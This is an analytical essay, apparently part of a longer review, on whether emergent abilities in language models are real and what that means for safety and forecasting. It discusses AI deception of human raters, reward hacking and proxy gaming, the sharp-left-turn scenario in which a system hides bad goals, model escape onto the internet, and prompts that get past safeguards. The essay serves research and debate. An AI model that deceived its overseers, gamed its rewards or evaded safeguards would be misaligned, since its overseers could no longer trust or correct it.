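Charts of emergent abilities usually show one training run for each model size. Each run begins from random parameter values and reads its examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what happens when only the seed changes. (An earlier version had the title "Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities".)

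In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer sums well and a group that failed. The team then plotted the scores of single seeds across model sizes, as most papers do. In a similar counting task, some seeds produced a sudden jump and others a fairly straight line, although the data and training settings were the same.

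If 20%, 50% and 80% of training runs succeed at three increasing model sizes, a developer who trains one model of each size has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the two smaller models fail and the largest succeed. The chart will then show an ability that appears at the largest size, although the chance of acquiring it rose steadily. In the addition experiment, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually.

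The one real threshold was a minimum size. Models below it never succeeded, and the successful group appeared suddenly at three layers or, in the series that varied width, at two attention heads per layer. Most runs at that size still failed, so a chart with one run per size will tend to show the ability appearing at a larger size than the smallest one at which it is possible.

To check whether strict scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two groups remained, even though this measure changes continuously. It is still demanding, since one bad token determines the result, but the team chose it because errors are rare and averaging over all the tokens would hide them.

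Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the team took Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per mixture with the 500-million-parameter model. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better every time with the 10% mixture. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

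A score near zero on a four-option test is worse than guessing and means the model did not give a valid answer, so much of this split reflects whether a copy learned the answer format rather than how much it knew. The grammar experiment is a better example of two real solutions. Models learned to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"), while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which produces an ungrammatical question here. The training questions fitted both rules. With one training mixture, three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored zero.

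Zhao and colleagues conclude that both sides of the debate missed something, because a model may either have an ability or lack it while the probability of acquiring it changes smoothly. Their experiments support this for small networks and partly reset models. It is unknown whether separate runs of a very large model would also fall into two groups, since hardly anyone can afford to train several. The paper also cites the "mirage" paper for a claim that 8% of the BIG-Bench jumps remain emergent. This figure appears to be the remainder after subtracting the 92% that occurred under exact match and multiple choice. If so, it counts jumps under other metrics and does not measure how many remain after rescoring.

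### Abrupt gains in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found very sharp gains at this stage in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen the solutions before.

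On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters found no complete solution even with 128 attempts per problem. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because there were none to reward. The team therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with complete solutions still extremely rare. The team then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to almost 100%.

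Partial-credit scores did not predict whether or when complete solutions would appear. On a harder family of puzzles, the scores also rose a little and levelled off, but the model never produced a complete solution. Training the model first on one set of easier puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the original family, while training it on another set of similar difficulty did not. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of reasoning each set required, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

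The team saw the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and in a task about simulating bouncing balls, where the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. But the published settings list only one random seed, so the length of the plateau may be partly due to chance.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a mathematical explanation. They analyse a simplified one-layer transformer on problems with L steps, where only the final answer earns a reward. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next step minus that of an unrelated one. Under the paper's assumptions, the average reward is roughly Δ^L, plus a small term for lucky guesses, and the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

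Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

The first factor has the same form as the exact-match formula in the 2023 reanalysis, but here the score drives the learning, whereas in the reanalysis it was applied to a finished model and changing the metric changed only the chart. With Δ at 0.5, the expression is about 0.016 for a five-step problem and less than one in two million for a 20-step problem, so the model learns almost nothing from the longer one. Once Δ is high enough, the signal grows and the model improves quickly. A researcher who rescored the model with a gentler metric might see the hidden progress, but the long plateau in complete solutions would remain.

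Whether training stalls depends on the mixture of problems. If problem lengths increase in small steps, progress on one length makes the next one learnable, and accuracy improves fairly steadily. Large gaps between lengths lead to a plateau followed by a jump. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to multiply. When they trained it on five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. When they included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another, and even the hardest reached an accuracy well above zero. When they used only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the nine-digit problems stayed at zero until the end. That run therefore shows the predicted plateau but not the jump that should follow it.

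## Which safety claims the reanalysis reached

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote one sentence about AI safety in their May 2023 preprint, saying that larger models might one day "without warning, acquire undesired mastery over dangerous capabilities". They cited four texts from 2022 for this claim: an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, a lecture by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and two posts by Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues at DeepMind about a scenario called the sharp left turn.

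The "mirage" preprint ends with a list of the publications whose claims it disputes: the GPT-3 paper, the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, the BIG-Bench paper and the catalogue by Wei and colleagues. None of the four safety texts is among them. The preprint cites those texts to explain why the question matters, so whether its result undermines them depends on what each author had argued.

Those authors, and the people who wrote about policy in 2023, made four claims that are easy to confuse:

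- Larger systems will behave in qualitatively new ways.
- Individual abilities, including dangerous ones, will appear sharply at scales that nobody can foresee.
- An AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new domains, while the methods that kept it safe stop working.
- Because nobody can foresee what larger models will do, governments should regulate their development, or developers should pause it.

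The reanalysis bears directly on the claim about individual abilities. It bears on the other three only where they borrow from that one.

### New behaviour in larger systems

Steinhardt's 2022 essay used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes with scale, and "phase transition" for the sharp cases. For example, a nuclear reaction starts suddenly when uranium is packed densely enough, whereas people gradually specialise in trades other than farming as a population grows. Both are emergence in his sense, so smooth curves don't contradict the basic claim that scale brings qualitative change.

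But Steinhardt used his definition to argue for a stronger claim, that emergence makes it partly self-defeating to predict the future by extending current trends, because one of those trends is that trends break. He wrote that most machine-learning researchers predict this way, and he was sympathetic to the habit. He dated four breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that future trends would break more and more often. The metric explanation can apply to such breaks, because a trend in exact-match scores may break while the number of wrong digits continues on its earlier trend.

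His examples differ in how exposed they are. The first four below are the dated ones, and he offered the rest as less clear-cut.

| Steinhardt's example | What changed | Exposed to the metric explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning becomes practical (about 1995) | Cheap storage let programs learn from large collections of data | No |
| Deep learning (about 2015) | Deep networks overtook simpler methods once data and computation were plentiful | No |
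| Few-shot learning (2020) | GPT-3 models went from 5 to 25 on a translation score between 100 and 400 million parameters | The sharpness perhaps, the new behaviour no |
| Grokking (2021) | Accuracy on unseen problems rose late and suddenly | Partly, but the change comes during training, which the reanalysis did not study |
| GPT-3's arithmetic | Scores rose sharply in the largest models | Yes, directly |
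| Gopher's fact-checking | Large versions began to make use of supplied evidence | Possibly, but outsiders could not rescore the model |
| Training to follow instructions | It made small models worse and large ones better | No |
| Reward hacking | Some larger systems abruptly began to exploit flaws in their reward | Not tested |
| AlphaZero's chess | The program acquired many chess concepts around training step 32,000 | Not tested |

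Two of the "no" entries, deep learning and instruction training, are reversals in which one method is worse at small scale and better at large scale. In the formulas of the reanalysis, raising the chance p of a correct token always improves both exact match and the count of wrong tokens. Switching between those metrics changes the shape of a curve but never which of two models is ahead, so it cannot remove a reversal. (Real metrics sometimes do disagree about which model is better, so this is a point about the 2023 explanation and no guarantee for every case.)

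The claim that breaks are becoming more frequent has weaker support. It depends on the two most recent examples, few-shot learning and grokking. Without them, Steinhardt has only two events, twenty years apart. They are also the two dated examples that a critic could try to rescore. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored neither, so their paper at most made this claim more doubtful. Steinhardt himself noted that selection and a bias towards recent events had probably affected his list, but he still offered to bet on further transitions.

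In a follow-up, he admitted that four cases were a weak basis for extrapolation and looked for others in biology, physics, computing and economics. Encoding a genome, for example, takes a large molecule such as DNA, and a fruit fly needs eyes of 16,000 cells for eyesight that is close to the minimum for detecting objects. He wrote that such comparisons had changed his view about as much as the machine learning examples had. They don't depend on the choice of benchmark metric, but they support only the modest claim that changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. They are not evidence that surprises in AI will come sharply or faster than before.

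In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, published in early 2023, before the reanalysis, Steinhardt proposed a way to guess which abilities would emerge. Training reliably lowers a model's loss as scale increases, so an ability that would help lower the loss, and that current models lack, is a good candidate for future emergence. The method doesn't predict when the ability will emerge or at what model size. In the same passage, he called emergent properties "by nature discontinuous", dropping the distinction he had drawn a year earlier between emergence and phase transitions. This makes it understandable that some readers took emergence to mean sudden jumps.

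### Dangerous abilities at a threshold

The claim that the reanalysis weakens most is in Steinhardt's earlier, shorter piece, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). Steinhardt wrote that emergent behaviour often appears quickly at some threshold, and that some new properties would appear "quite suddenly". His most striking example was GPT-3's arithmetic, which arrived with a thirtyfold increase in model size. He added that a risky ability such as hacking could enable new kinds of misuse without leaving enough time to respond.

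Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. If exact-match scoring produced much of the jump in its accuracy, then arithmetic is poor evidence that hacking ability would appear with no trace in smaller models. This weakens the argument for such a surprise, which had little other support in 2021. But the reanalysis leaves open whether hacking would show a trace, because breaking into a computer takes a chain of correct steps, and Barak's hurdle applies to it as much as to any other long task.

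The other half of the 2021 argument concerns institutions and does not depend on sharp jumps. Steinhardt estimated that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from first appearing to being everywhere, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. He noted that a full policy response to the coronavirus pandemic took more than a year. He also thought AI was becoming harder to correct, because developers build many applications on the same few large models, and a flaw in the shared training data is difficult to fix afterwards. If Steinhardt is right about the pace of institutions, even a smooth improvement over five years could outpace their response.

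He also expected AI systems to become deceptive, for reasons that don't depend on the shape of any curve. Developers increasingly train models on human ratings, and a model can sometimes earn a better rating by misleading the rater. Better planning and more awareness of context make such deception easier. Anyone who rejects this argument has to dispute either the incentive or the claim that planning will improve.

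Only part of Hendrycks's lecture concerns abilities that arrive without warning, so it is an odd citation for them. The lecture is from an online course that introduces machine-learning students to safety research. According to one reader's notes, *Summary of ML Safety Course*, Hendrycks taught that abilities are hard to predict because they do not always increase linearly with model size, and that they can rise suddenly late in training, as in grokking. Non-linearity alone does not make abilities hard to predict, since loss also falls non-linearly with scale and is the most predictable quantity in the field. The reanalysis applies to the lecture's non-linear examples where they are jumps in benchmark scores.

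Much of the lecture was about a different problem, which the course called proxy gaming. A developer who cannot measure the real goal trains the system on a substitute, and the system learns to score higher on the substitute in ways that harm the real goal. The notes describe detecting this by comparing the system's behaviour with that of a trusted system. The behaviour is "emergent" in the sense that nobody programmed it, whether it appears sharply or gradually. A smoother metric could even make the problem worse if the system learns to exploit that metric too.

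### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, put forward the sharp left turn in a hypothetical story. Researchers test an AI system in games to make sure that it lets people shut it down. They train it on moral dilemmas and find that it learns the right answers as readily as it learns anything else. They conclude that making AI safe was easy. Then the system's abilities improve quickly in situations unlike those it trained on, but its good behaviour does not carry over.

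Krakovna and her colleagues tried to make the story precise enough to argue about. Their version has three main claims. First, a system's capabilities generalise far, so it performs well in domains it wasn't trained for. Second, alignment techniques (methods for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) that worked on earlier systems fail during this transition. Third, people cannot intervene, because they either don't notice in time or notice but make too little progress.

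Krakovna's group attached two optional claims to the part about capabilities, both of which would increase the danger if true. The first is that abilities in different domains generalise at the same time. The second is that they do so in "a discrete phase transition" instead of continuously. Only the second claim resembles anything that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and Krakovna's group had marked it as optional a few months before the reanalysis came out.

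The sharp left turn only loosely resembles a jump on a benchmark curve. A benchmark curve shows scores on one task across a family of finished models, whereas the sharp left turn concerns one system whose abilities spread across many tasks, perhaps without any change in its size. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that a system might start to improve by some route faster than training, much as human culture outpaces genetic evolution. For example, it could write notes to itself and build on them, or work out a better way to reason. Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic answers provides no evidence for or against that possibility.

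The mechanism they proposed for a rapid transition, which they called a capability overhang, even assumes smooth progress in the underlying skills. Many of a system's skills improve continuously, but they are of limited use because one other skill is missing. When the system acquires that skill, the others suddenly become useful. Their candidate for the missing skill was situational awareness, meaning that the system understands what it is and how its developers train and use it.

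For example, suppose a task requires five skills, which succeed or fail independently. A system that is 95% reliable at four of them and 5% reliable at the fifth completes about 4% of tasks. If its reliability on the fifth skill rises to 90%, it completes about 73%, although its average reliability over the five skills rises only from 77% to 94%. Someone who tracked only the average would see steady improvement and have little idea that the system had become useful for the whole task, whereas tracking each skill separately would have shown which one was missing. The calculation multiplies success rates as the reanalysis does, with skills in place of tokens, so a person can accept the 2023 explanation in full and still believe in an overhang.

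The other post by Krakovna's group is even less related to the metric dispute. It describes a plan for surviving a sharp left turn, in which developers first find a system with beneficial goals and then rely on it to preserve those goals as its abilities grow. A system that already has good goals when it becomes aware of its situation would have a reason to protect them, and might even avoid a change in its own thinking that it expected to corrupt them, whereas a system with bad goals may learn to hide them. But if the ability to reflect on goals arrives together with all the other abilities, the system cannot prepare, and the plan fails.

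The group's best analogy was human values, which survived the development of language and writing. They gave it little weight because people may have kept those values for reasons other than a deliberate effort to preserve them. One reader objected that the post had missed the main danger, which is that a system keeps its old goals but does something terrible once it is powerful enough to pursue them properly. These arguments are about what training instils in a system, so whether benchmark curves are smooth or sharp does not help settle them.

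Stanford HAI nevertheless told its readers that emergent properties are "sometimes called 'sharp left turns'" because of the sharp change on the graphs. On that reading, evidence that a benchmark curve is smooth is also evidence that the whole "sharp left turn" scenario is mistaken. The scenario does have serious problems (Soares anticipated the complaint that it is unfalsifiable), but they don't depend on whether a benchmark is scored by exact match or token edit distance.

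### Regulation and a pause

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments. Stanford HAI reported that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it. They described the pause as a step back from a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

That phrase contains several complaints, and the reanalysis addresses one of them and part of another. If most published jumps come from harsh scoring, "emergent capabilities," in the sense of sudden ones, are a weak reason for a pause. The complaint that models are "unpredictable" also loses some force, though a model can surprise people without any jump, as the reoffending experiment showed. The reanalysis doesn't make models less of a black box, because a smooth score doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. It also doesn't address the complaint about a race,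 which concerns how companies behave.

Other policy writers relied on a more careful premise. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper on testing AI systems before they can do harm, starts from the observation that general-purpose systems have tended to show new abilities that were hard to forecast, including harmful ones their developers did not intend. It cites Ganguli and colleagues for this and warns that future systems may acquire more dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. It then argues for testing both what a system can do and whether it is inclined to do harm, and for using the results in decisions about training, release and security.

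This argument depends on abilities being hard to forecast, not on their appearing suddenly. Even if every ability in every future model improved along a smooth curve, a developer would still have to think of the ability and test for it to find out where on the curve a given model stood. Anyone who accepts the reanalysis has, if anything, more reason to test small models carefully, because it implies that they show weak signs of an ability that careful tests can detect.

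Markus Anderljung and colleagues used a similar premise in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 proposal for regulating the most capable models. They argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, people can misuse a model after its release, and its capabilities are difficult to keep from spreading to others. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and a way to enforce compliance. The mirage paper's explanation weakens only the first reason, and only to the extent that the surprises were jumps in benchmark scores. It doesn't affect the other two, because a stolen or misused model is just as dangerous if its abilities grew gradually.

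A pause is more drastic than testing or registration, so it needs a stronger premise. Developers who could forecast a model's dangerous abilities from smaller models would have a reasonable case for continuing, because they could stop before reaching the dangerous size. The reanalysis offered some hope of such forecasts but did not supply one for any dangerous ability. Its advice on openness was modest; Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that science can suffer when companies withhold models and their outputs from independent researchers.

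### From smooth curves to reassurance

People soon used the reanalysis to argue that worries about AI were exaggerated, and Schaeffer was one of the first. Stanford HAI asked him about the pause letter's concern in May 2023 and suggested in its article that the new paper could perhaps resolve it. He said artificial general intelligence might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Stanford HAI went further than this quotation and told readers that there was no need to worry about developing such a system by accident.

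The preprint does not support the article's claim that general intelligence could be seen coming, because it did not forecast what any larger model could do. To make such a forecast, someone would have to know which smooth quantity to measure and what value of it to worry about. The article also overstated the preprint's results. It said that 25 of 29 metrics revealed continuous, linear growth in ability. The preprint counts 39 metrics, and finding no listed jump under 35 of them is not the same as measuring linear growth under each one.

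CSET illustrated how hard the measurement could be with a study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Groups of people drew up plans for a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some without. The groups and the judges who scored the plans spent hundreds of hours on this, and the models of the day did not seem to help. CSET asked whether any easily measured, continuous quantity would reveal at what scale a future model would start to help significantly. One may exist, but counting wrong digits, which works for arithmetic, would not find it. Schaeffer's reassurance depends on having a metric that changes gradually with scale, and there is usually no such metric for the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

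Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning to a large online audience, made the most ambitious use of the paper. In his 2024 column *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he argued that most abilities develop slowly and that an AI's ability to deceive will too. His example was a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter asked her three-year-old brother to mislead him about where she was hiding, but whispered so loudly that he heard the whole plan. He wrote that as long as developers keep testing and monitoring their systems, there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

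He illustrated the metric argument with a combination lock that opens only if all ten digits are right, but the example works against his conclusion. At 80% accuracy per digit, the lock opens 11% of the time, and at 95% it opens 60% of the time. If the lock protects something dangerous, its owner cares about how often it opens. The smooth improvement on single digits is reassuring only if somebody is measuring single-digit accuracy and knows how many digits the lock has.

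Ng also assumes, without argument, that gradual improvement means ample time. The reanalysis plots scores against the number of parameters, which developers can increase quickly, and gives no figure in months or years. CSET noted that researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out trials of its usefulness for biological weapons. The results were reassuring, but by then the model had long been in public use.

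Deception is also an awkward example for this argument. Ng caught his children because they were bad at it, and clumsy early attempts by an AI system might well give people the same warning. But as a system gets better at deception, it also gets better at avoiding notice. People would then catch fewer attempts and may believe the problem is going away, even if the underlying skill is steadily improving. Ng may still turn out to be right about deception, especially if weak systems attempt it often and developers take those attempts seriously. He would be right because of how people monitored their systems, and the 2023 paper provides no evidence about that.

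The reanalysis reached Congress in December 2023. A bipartisan group of six House Science Committee members wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, about the scientific merit of work for its new AI Safety Institute. They mentioned research that had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET took this to mean that the mirage paper had debunked the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

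On that reading, the committee claimed more than the paper did, and "disputed" would have been accurate. The paper's conclusion had already been softened for the final version, which appeared at NeurIPS the same month.

The error matters because the letter went to a standards agency deciding what safety research to support. The agency could take "debunked" to mean that unforeseen abilities are no longer worth studying. CSET drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dispute and called for significantly more research into measuring and predicting what language models can do, including their effects outside benchmarks.

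## Unpredictability restated: explained afterwards or forecast in advance

Schaeffer's assurance that people would see general intelligence coming depends on someone watching the right curve beforehand. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their curves afterwards, and in their abstract they limit their explanation to "fixed model outputs", meaning answers that existing models have already given. Once researchers have those answers, they can try several metrics and keep one that rises smoothly, but a forecaster has to choose the metric before the larger model exists. The forecaster must also decide how to extend the curve and how to convert the result into the all-or-nothing score that matters.

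After the preprint came out, several people who still considered abilities unpredictable granted that a smooth curve often exists, but doubted that anyone could find it in advance.

### Extending a smooth curve

A smooth curve is easy to find, because stretching the vertical axis in the right places turns any score that keeps rising into a straight line. GPT-3's last three addition scores, 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%, lie on a straight line if the vertical axis spaces them in the same proportions as the horizontal axis spaces the model sizes. But nobody could have known where to put 80.4% on that axis before the largest model was tested.

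The metrics in the reanalysis are less arbitrary than this, since there is a reason to expect the chance of a correct token to rise smoothly. Even so, GPT-3's addition scores show that a reasonable metric may be of little help in forecasting. Under the earlier rough assumption of three tokens per answer, the chance p of a correct token rose from about 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.21 for the one with 6.7 billion parameters, which is roughly 0.054 for each tenfold increase in size. Extending that line to 175 billion parameters gives a p of about 0.29 and an exact-match score of about 2%, but the model of that size actually scored 80.4%.

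The forecast is still unreliable when the 13-billion-parameter model is added. A line through that model and the one before it is so steep that p reaches 1.34 at 175 billion parameters, which is impossible for a probability. A forecaster would probably read this as a perfect score. One extra model therefore changes the forecast from almost complete failure to complete success, and a forecaster can't tell from the scores alone which line to trust.

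This test is harsh because it infers p from the exact-match scores instead of measuring it. The probabilities that the small models gave to the correct digits might have provided an earlier signal, but someone would have had to record them and trust them over a score near zero.

### The argument on LessWrong

On 2 May 2023, Matthew Barnett posted the preprint's abstract on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety discuss research. He thought the result was important because, if abilities are predictable, people can forecast dangerous ones instead of being surprised by them. He thought this strengthened the case for building many benchmarks to measure how capabilities improve with scale. He also saw the result as some evidence against the idea that understanding is discontinuous, with important abilities suddenly coming together at some level. He loosely connected this idea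 with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability.

His point about forecasting is conditional, and the reanalysis had not shown that the condition holds for any larger model. The point about understanding is even weaker. One reader who recommended the paper still called it very weak evidence on that question. The experiments examined how particular tasks were scored, and a capability overhang like the one Krakovna's group described can occur even if every underlying skill improves smoothly.

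Another commenter accepted that stable metrics might exist, but did not know what to do with one that had no known connection to real tasks. At what perplexity could a model rework a large program on its own, develop a new pathogen or meaningfully improve its own training? (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.)

The commenter quoted an older mock interview with a forecaster who extends loss curves. The interviewer asks how low the loss must go before a model can break into computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster doesn't know, but offers to draw the line further. He also can't say at what size a model will learn well from a few examples.

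That dialogue treats the board game Go as an exception, because a player's Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses, measures what a Go program is meant to do. Language models have no equivalent rating for the abilities that worry people most. The writer suspected that the overall loss curve is smooth only because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and breakthrough. If so, the smooth average gives no reason to expect hacking ability to improve smoothly.

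A defender of trend lines replied to the dialogue that the spikes in ability looked like measurement artefacts, and offered to predict whether any particular measurement someone described would show a spike. This offer goes further than redrawing a published chart, because a prediction made in advance can turn out to be wrong.

In the discussion on Barnett's post, one participant argued that if a benchmark measures hacking well, and researchers know how to correct for the metric's shape, they can work out in advance what scale a given level of skill requires. The sceptical commenter had not seen this approach succeed. In the cases they remembered, either the benchmark was not very smooth or its scores stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time.

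When the other participant asked for examples, the commenter listed Go ratings, arithmetic, the point at which step-by-step reasoning starts to help, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which seemed to have had almost no precursor. The list is weak evidence because it came from memory and had no charts. The other participant had no working example for hacking either, and blamed a lack of effort. That participant thought even mathematics, which is far easier to score, had very few high-quality benchmarks.

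An example from this exchange illustrates why forecasting matters even if a jump is real. Suppose one person claims that language models will suddenly become competent hackers when training uses 10^28 arithmetic operations, and another claims that this will happen at an amount of computation nobody can know beforehand. Both describe a sudden jump in a dangerous ability, but only the first gives developers and governments a point to prepare for. If the reanalysis could make that point predictable, it would be valuable to safety even if the ability still appeared just as suddenly.

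### Metrics chosen in hindsight

In reply to this hope, a critic asked which rescaling a forecaster should use in advance, since anyone can rescale a metric in hindsight. The critic found the original jumps interesting because they occurred under ordinary accuracy, which researchers had chosen before they knew how the scores would change with scale. Nobody had designed BIG-Bench to produce jumps. The critic had collected many of the early examples and recalled that the researchers who first published them had mostly not drawn attention to them. The replacement metrics, one for arithmetic and another for multiple choice, appeared afterwards.

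The answer was that someone who had never heard of emergent abilities might still want to give partial credit for an answer that is nearly right. Researchers may have overlooked partial credit because they copied the way people mark students, where markers have limited time and cannot see the probabilities behind an answer.

This defender also predicted that if researchers kept using token edit distance and the Brier score, most benchmarks would continue to show progress without jumps under those metrics. A correct prediction would count against the charge that the Stanford team had merely fitted a curve to known results. About two and a half years later, a critic asked what the metrics had successfully predicted in the meantime.

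Predicting that a metric will improve smoothly is useful only if that metric carries information about the strict one. Du and colleagues found that Brier scores on MMLU improved while the models were still only guessing. Those scores would have matched the defender's prediction without indicating when the models would start to answer correctly.

Another participant doubted that statisticians could predict an S-shaped curve before its midpoint, where the rise is steepest. The mathematics supports this doubt. Let x be the number of times a developer has doubled a model's size, K the highest score the model can ever reach, and m the point at which the score is half of K. A simple S-curve is

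score(x) = K / (1 + e^(−(x − m)))

Well before the midpoint, this is approximately

score(x) ≈ K · e^(x − m)

The early scores therefore determine only a combination of K and m, not each value separately. At this stage, a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. In the table, one ability has its midpoint at 10 doublings and will approach 100%, while the other has its midpoint at 7.7 doublings and will never pass 10%.

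| Doublings in size | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.63% |
| 7 | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 88% | 9.9% |

After five doublings, the model would answer about 13 of 2,000 test questions correctly in either case. A better metric would not remove this difficulty, but it could give the forecaster data from further along the curve. In the earlier example with five-token answers, partial credit is already at 50% when the strict score is barely above zero.

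That is a good reason to build such metrics beforehand, as one of the paper's more hopeful readers urged. This reader wrote that an AI that can design 90% of a pathogen may do no harm, while one that can design all of it could kill everyone. Researchers could still look for continuous measures that correlate with the finished design, use larger test sets and test more model sizes. The reader thought it self-defeating to declare that deception will be emergent and therefore give up on predicting it. This is a proposal for research, since the reader also expected good measures to be hard to design.

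A brief comment near the end of the discussion proposed a clear test of whether an ability's emergence was a mirage. It was a mirage if some smooth measure, extrapolated from smaller models, can predict whether the model now in training will have the ability, and not otherwise. Wei had asked for much the same proof. An advantage of the test is that it applies to each ability separately, so a smooth measure could predict arithmetic but not hacking.

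### CSET's version for policymakers

In an explainer, CSET uses the argument about hindsight to advise policymakers. It accepts that continuous metrics can make apparently sudden abilities more predictable, but points out that researchers developed those metrics only after the jumps were known. It therefore leaves open whether anyone can predict performance at untested scales.

The explainer is less accurate where it says that token edit distance let the researchers "directly predict" the sudden changes in three-digit addition. The Stanford team's addition problems had four digits, and its models already existed, so "predict" can only mean that one metric explains the shape of another. A policymaker could easily think the team had forecast the jump.

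CSET's main objection concerns complicated tasks. A computer can score the answer to a sum digit by digit. But to plot a trend in how much models help with biological attacks, researchers would have to repeat something like RAND's laborious trials with models of several sizes. They would also need to divide a plan into parts whose scores add up to something meaningful. A plan that is excellent in most respects may fail because one element is missing, and judges may not know beforehand which element that will be.

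A cheaper test, such as a set of questions about laboratory methods, could stand in for the full trial. But somebody would have to show that its scores track how useful a model's help is, and the most direct way to do this is to run the expensive trials on models that do help. By then the forecast would be too late for the first dangerous model, though it might still be useful for later ones.

Abilities that nobody thought to measure are a separate problem, and CSET considers them impossible to predict. No choice of metric helps if there is no test to apply it to. Ganguli and colleagues described such hidden abilities in 2022, and the reanalysis could not have covered them because it began with a list of known jumps.

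CSET adds that even testing a finished model does not establish everything it can do, because people discover ways to get more out of a model after its training ends. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, can make it much better at mathematics without any change to its parameters. A forecast that is accurate for one way of prompting a model can therefore understate what users will achieve with it. Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than at ruling it out. An automated search, for instance, may find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards even if an expert could not.

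Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not be enough for policymakers, who care about effects in the world. CSET thinks these effects may be harder to predict than the scores. It calls the record of earlier forecasts mixed, citing Steinhardt's contests, in which forecasters badly underestimated 2022 scores but did much better for 2023.

CSET discusses gradual metrics at length but still warns in its conclusions that "unpredictable and sudden jumps" could leave too little time to respond. Much of its argument, however, requires only that abilities be unpredictable.

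### Who changed position

CSET's explainer still warns about sudden jumps, but it restates the safety claim and credits the mirage paper for part of the change. It no longer treats a jump on a chart as enough to show that an ability was unforeseeable, and it attributes the remaining unpredictability to the difficulty of choosing the right measure in advance.

People in the LessWrong discussion revised their views less than its length might suggest. Barnett credited the preprint with weakening an argument about sudden understanding, but did not say he had ever accepted that argument. The commenter who quoted the mock interview described their reaction as a continuation of an old one. Outside the forum, Wei still claimed that emergence cannot easily be predicted by extending the curves of smaller models. The reanalysis mainly led these people to say more exactly what they meant by "unpredictable".

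One participant did report a change of mind, in a much later comment that mentions a 2025 mathematics contest. This person had come to believe that most emergent abilities reflected how much text the models had read and how badly people had underestimated the size of the internet. They also raised an even more skeptical view, that most of the jumps were data contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training text.

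The evidence in the comment comes from the AIME, an American contest for strong school students. Small models had scored between 25% and 50% on new problems, which surprised an observer who had expected scores close to zero. The observer checked three of the problems and found an identical or very similar question online for each. This suggests contamination, but three problems is a small sample, and a model that adapts a solution from a similar problem may have learned something general. Contamination cannot explain the jump in GPT-3's addition scores, because OpenAI had searched the training text and found very few of the addition problems in it.

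This change of mind therefore doesn't support the metric explanation, although both imply that the jumps were less mysterious than they looked. The two explanations also have different consequences for forecasting. If harsh scoring hides gradual progress, a better metric applied to small models may reveal it. If a score depends on whether the training text contains similar problems, a forecaster has to know what the developer will put into the next model's training data, and companies mostly keep that private.

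## Predicting task performance before training

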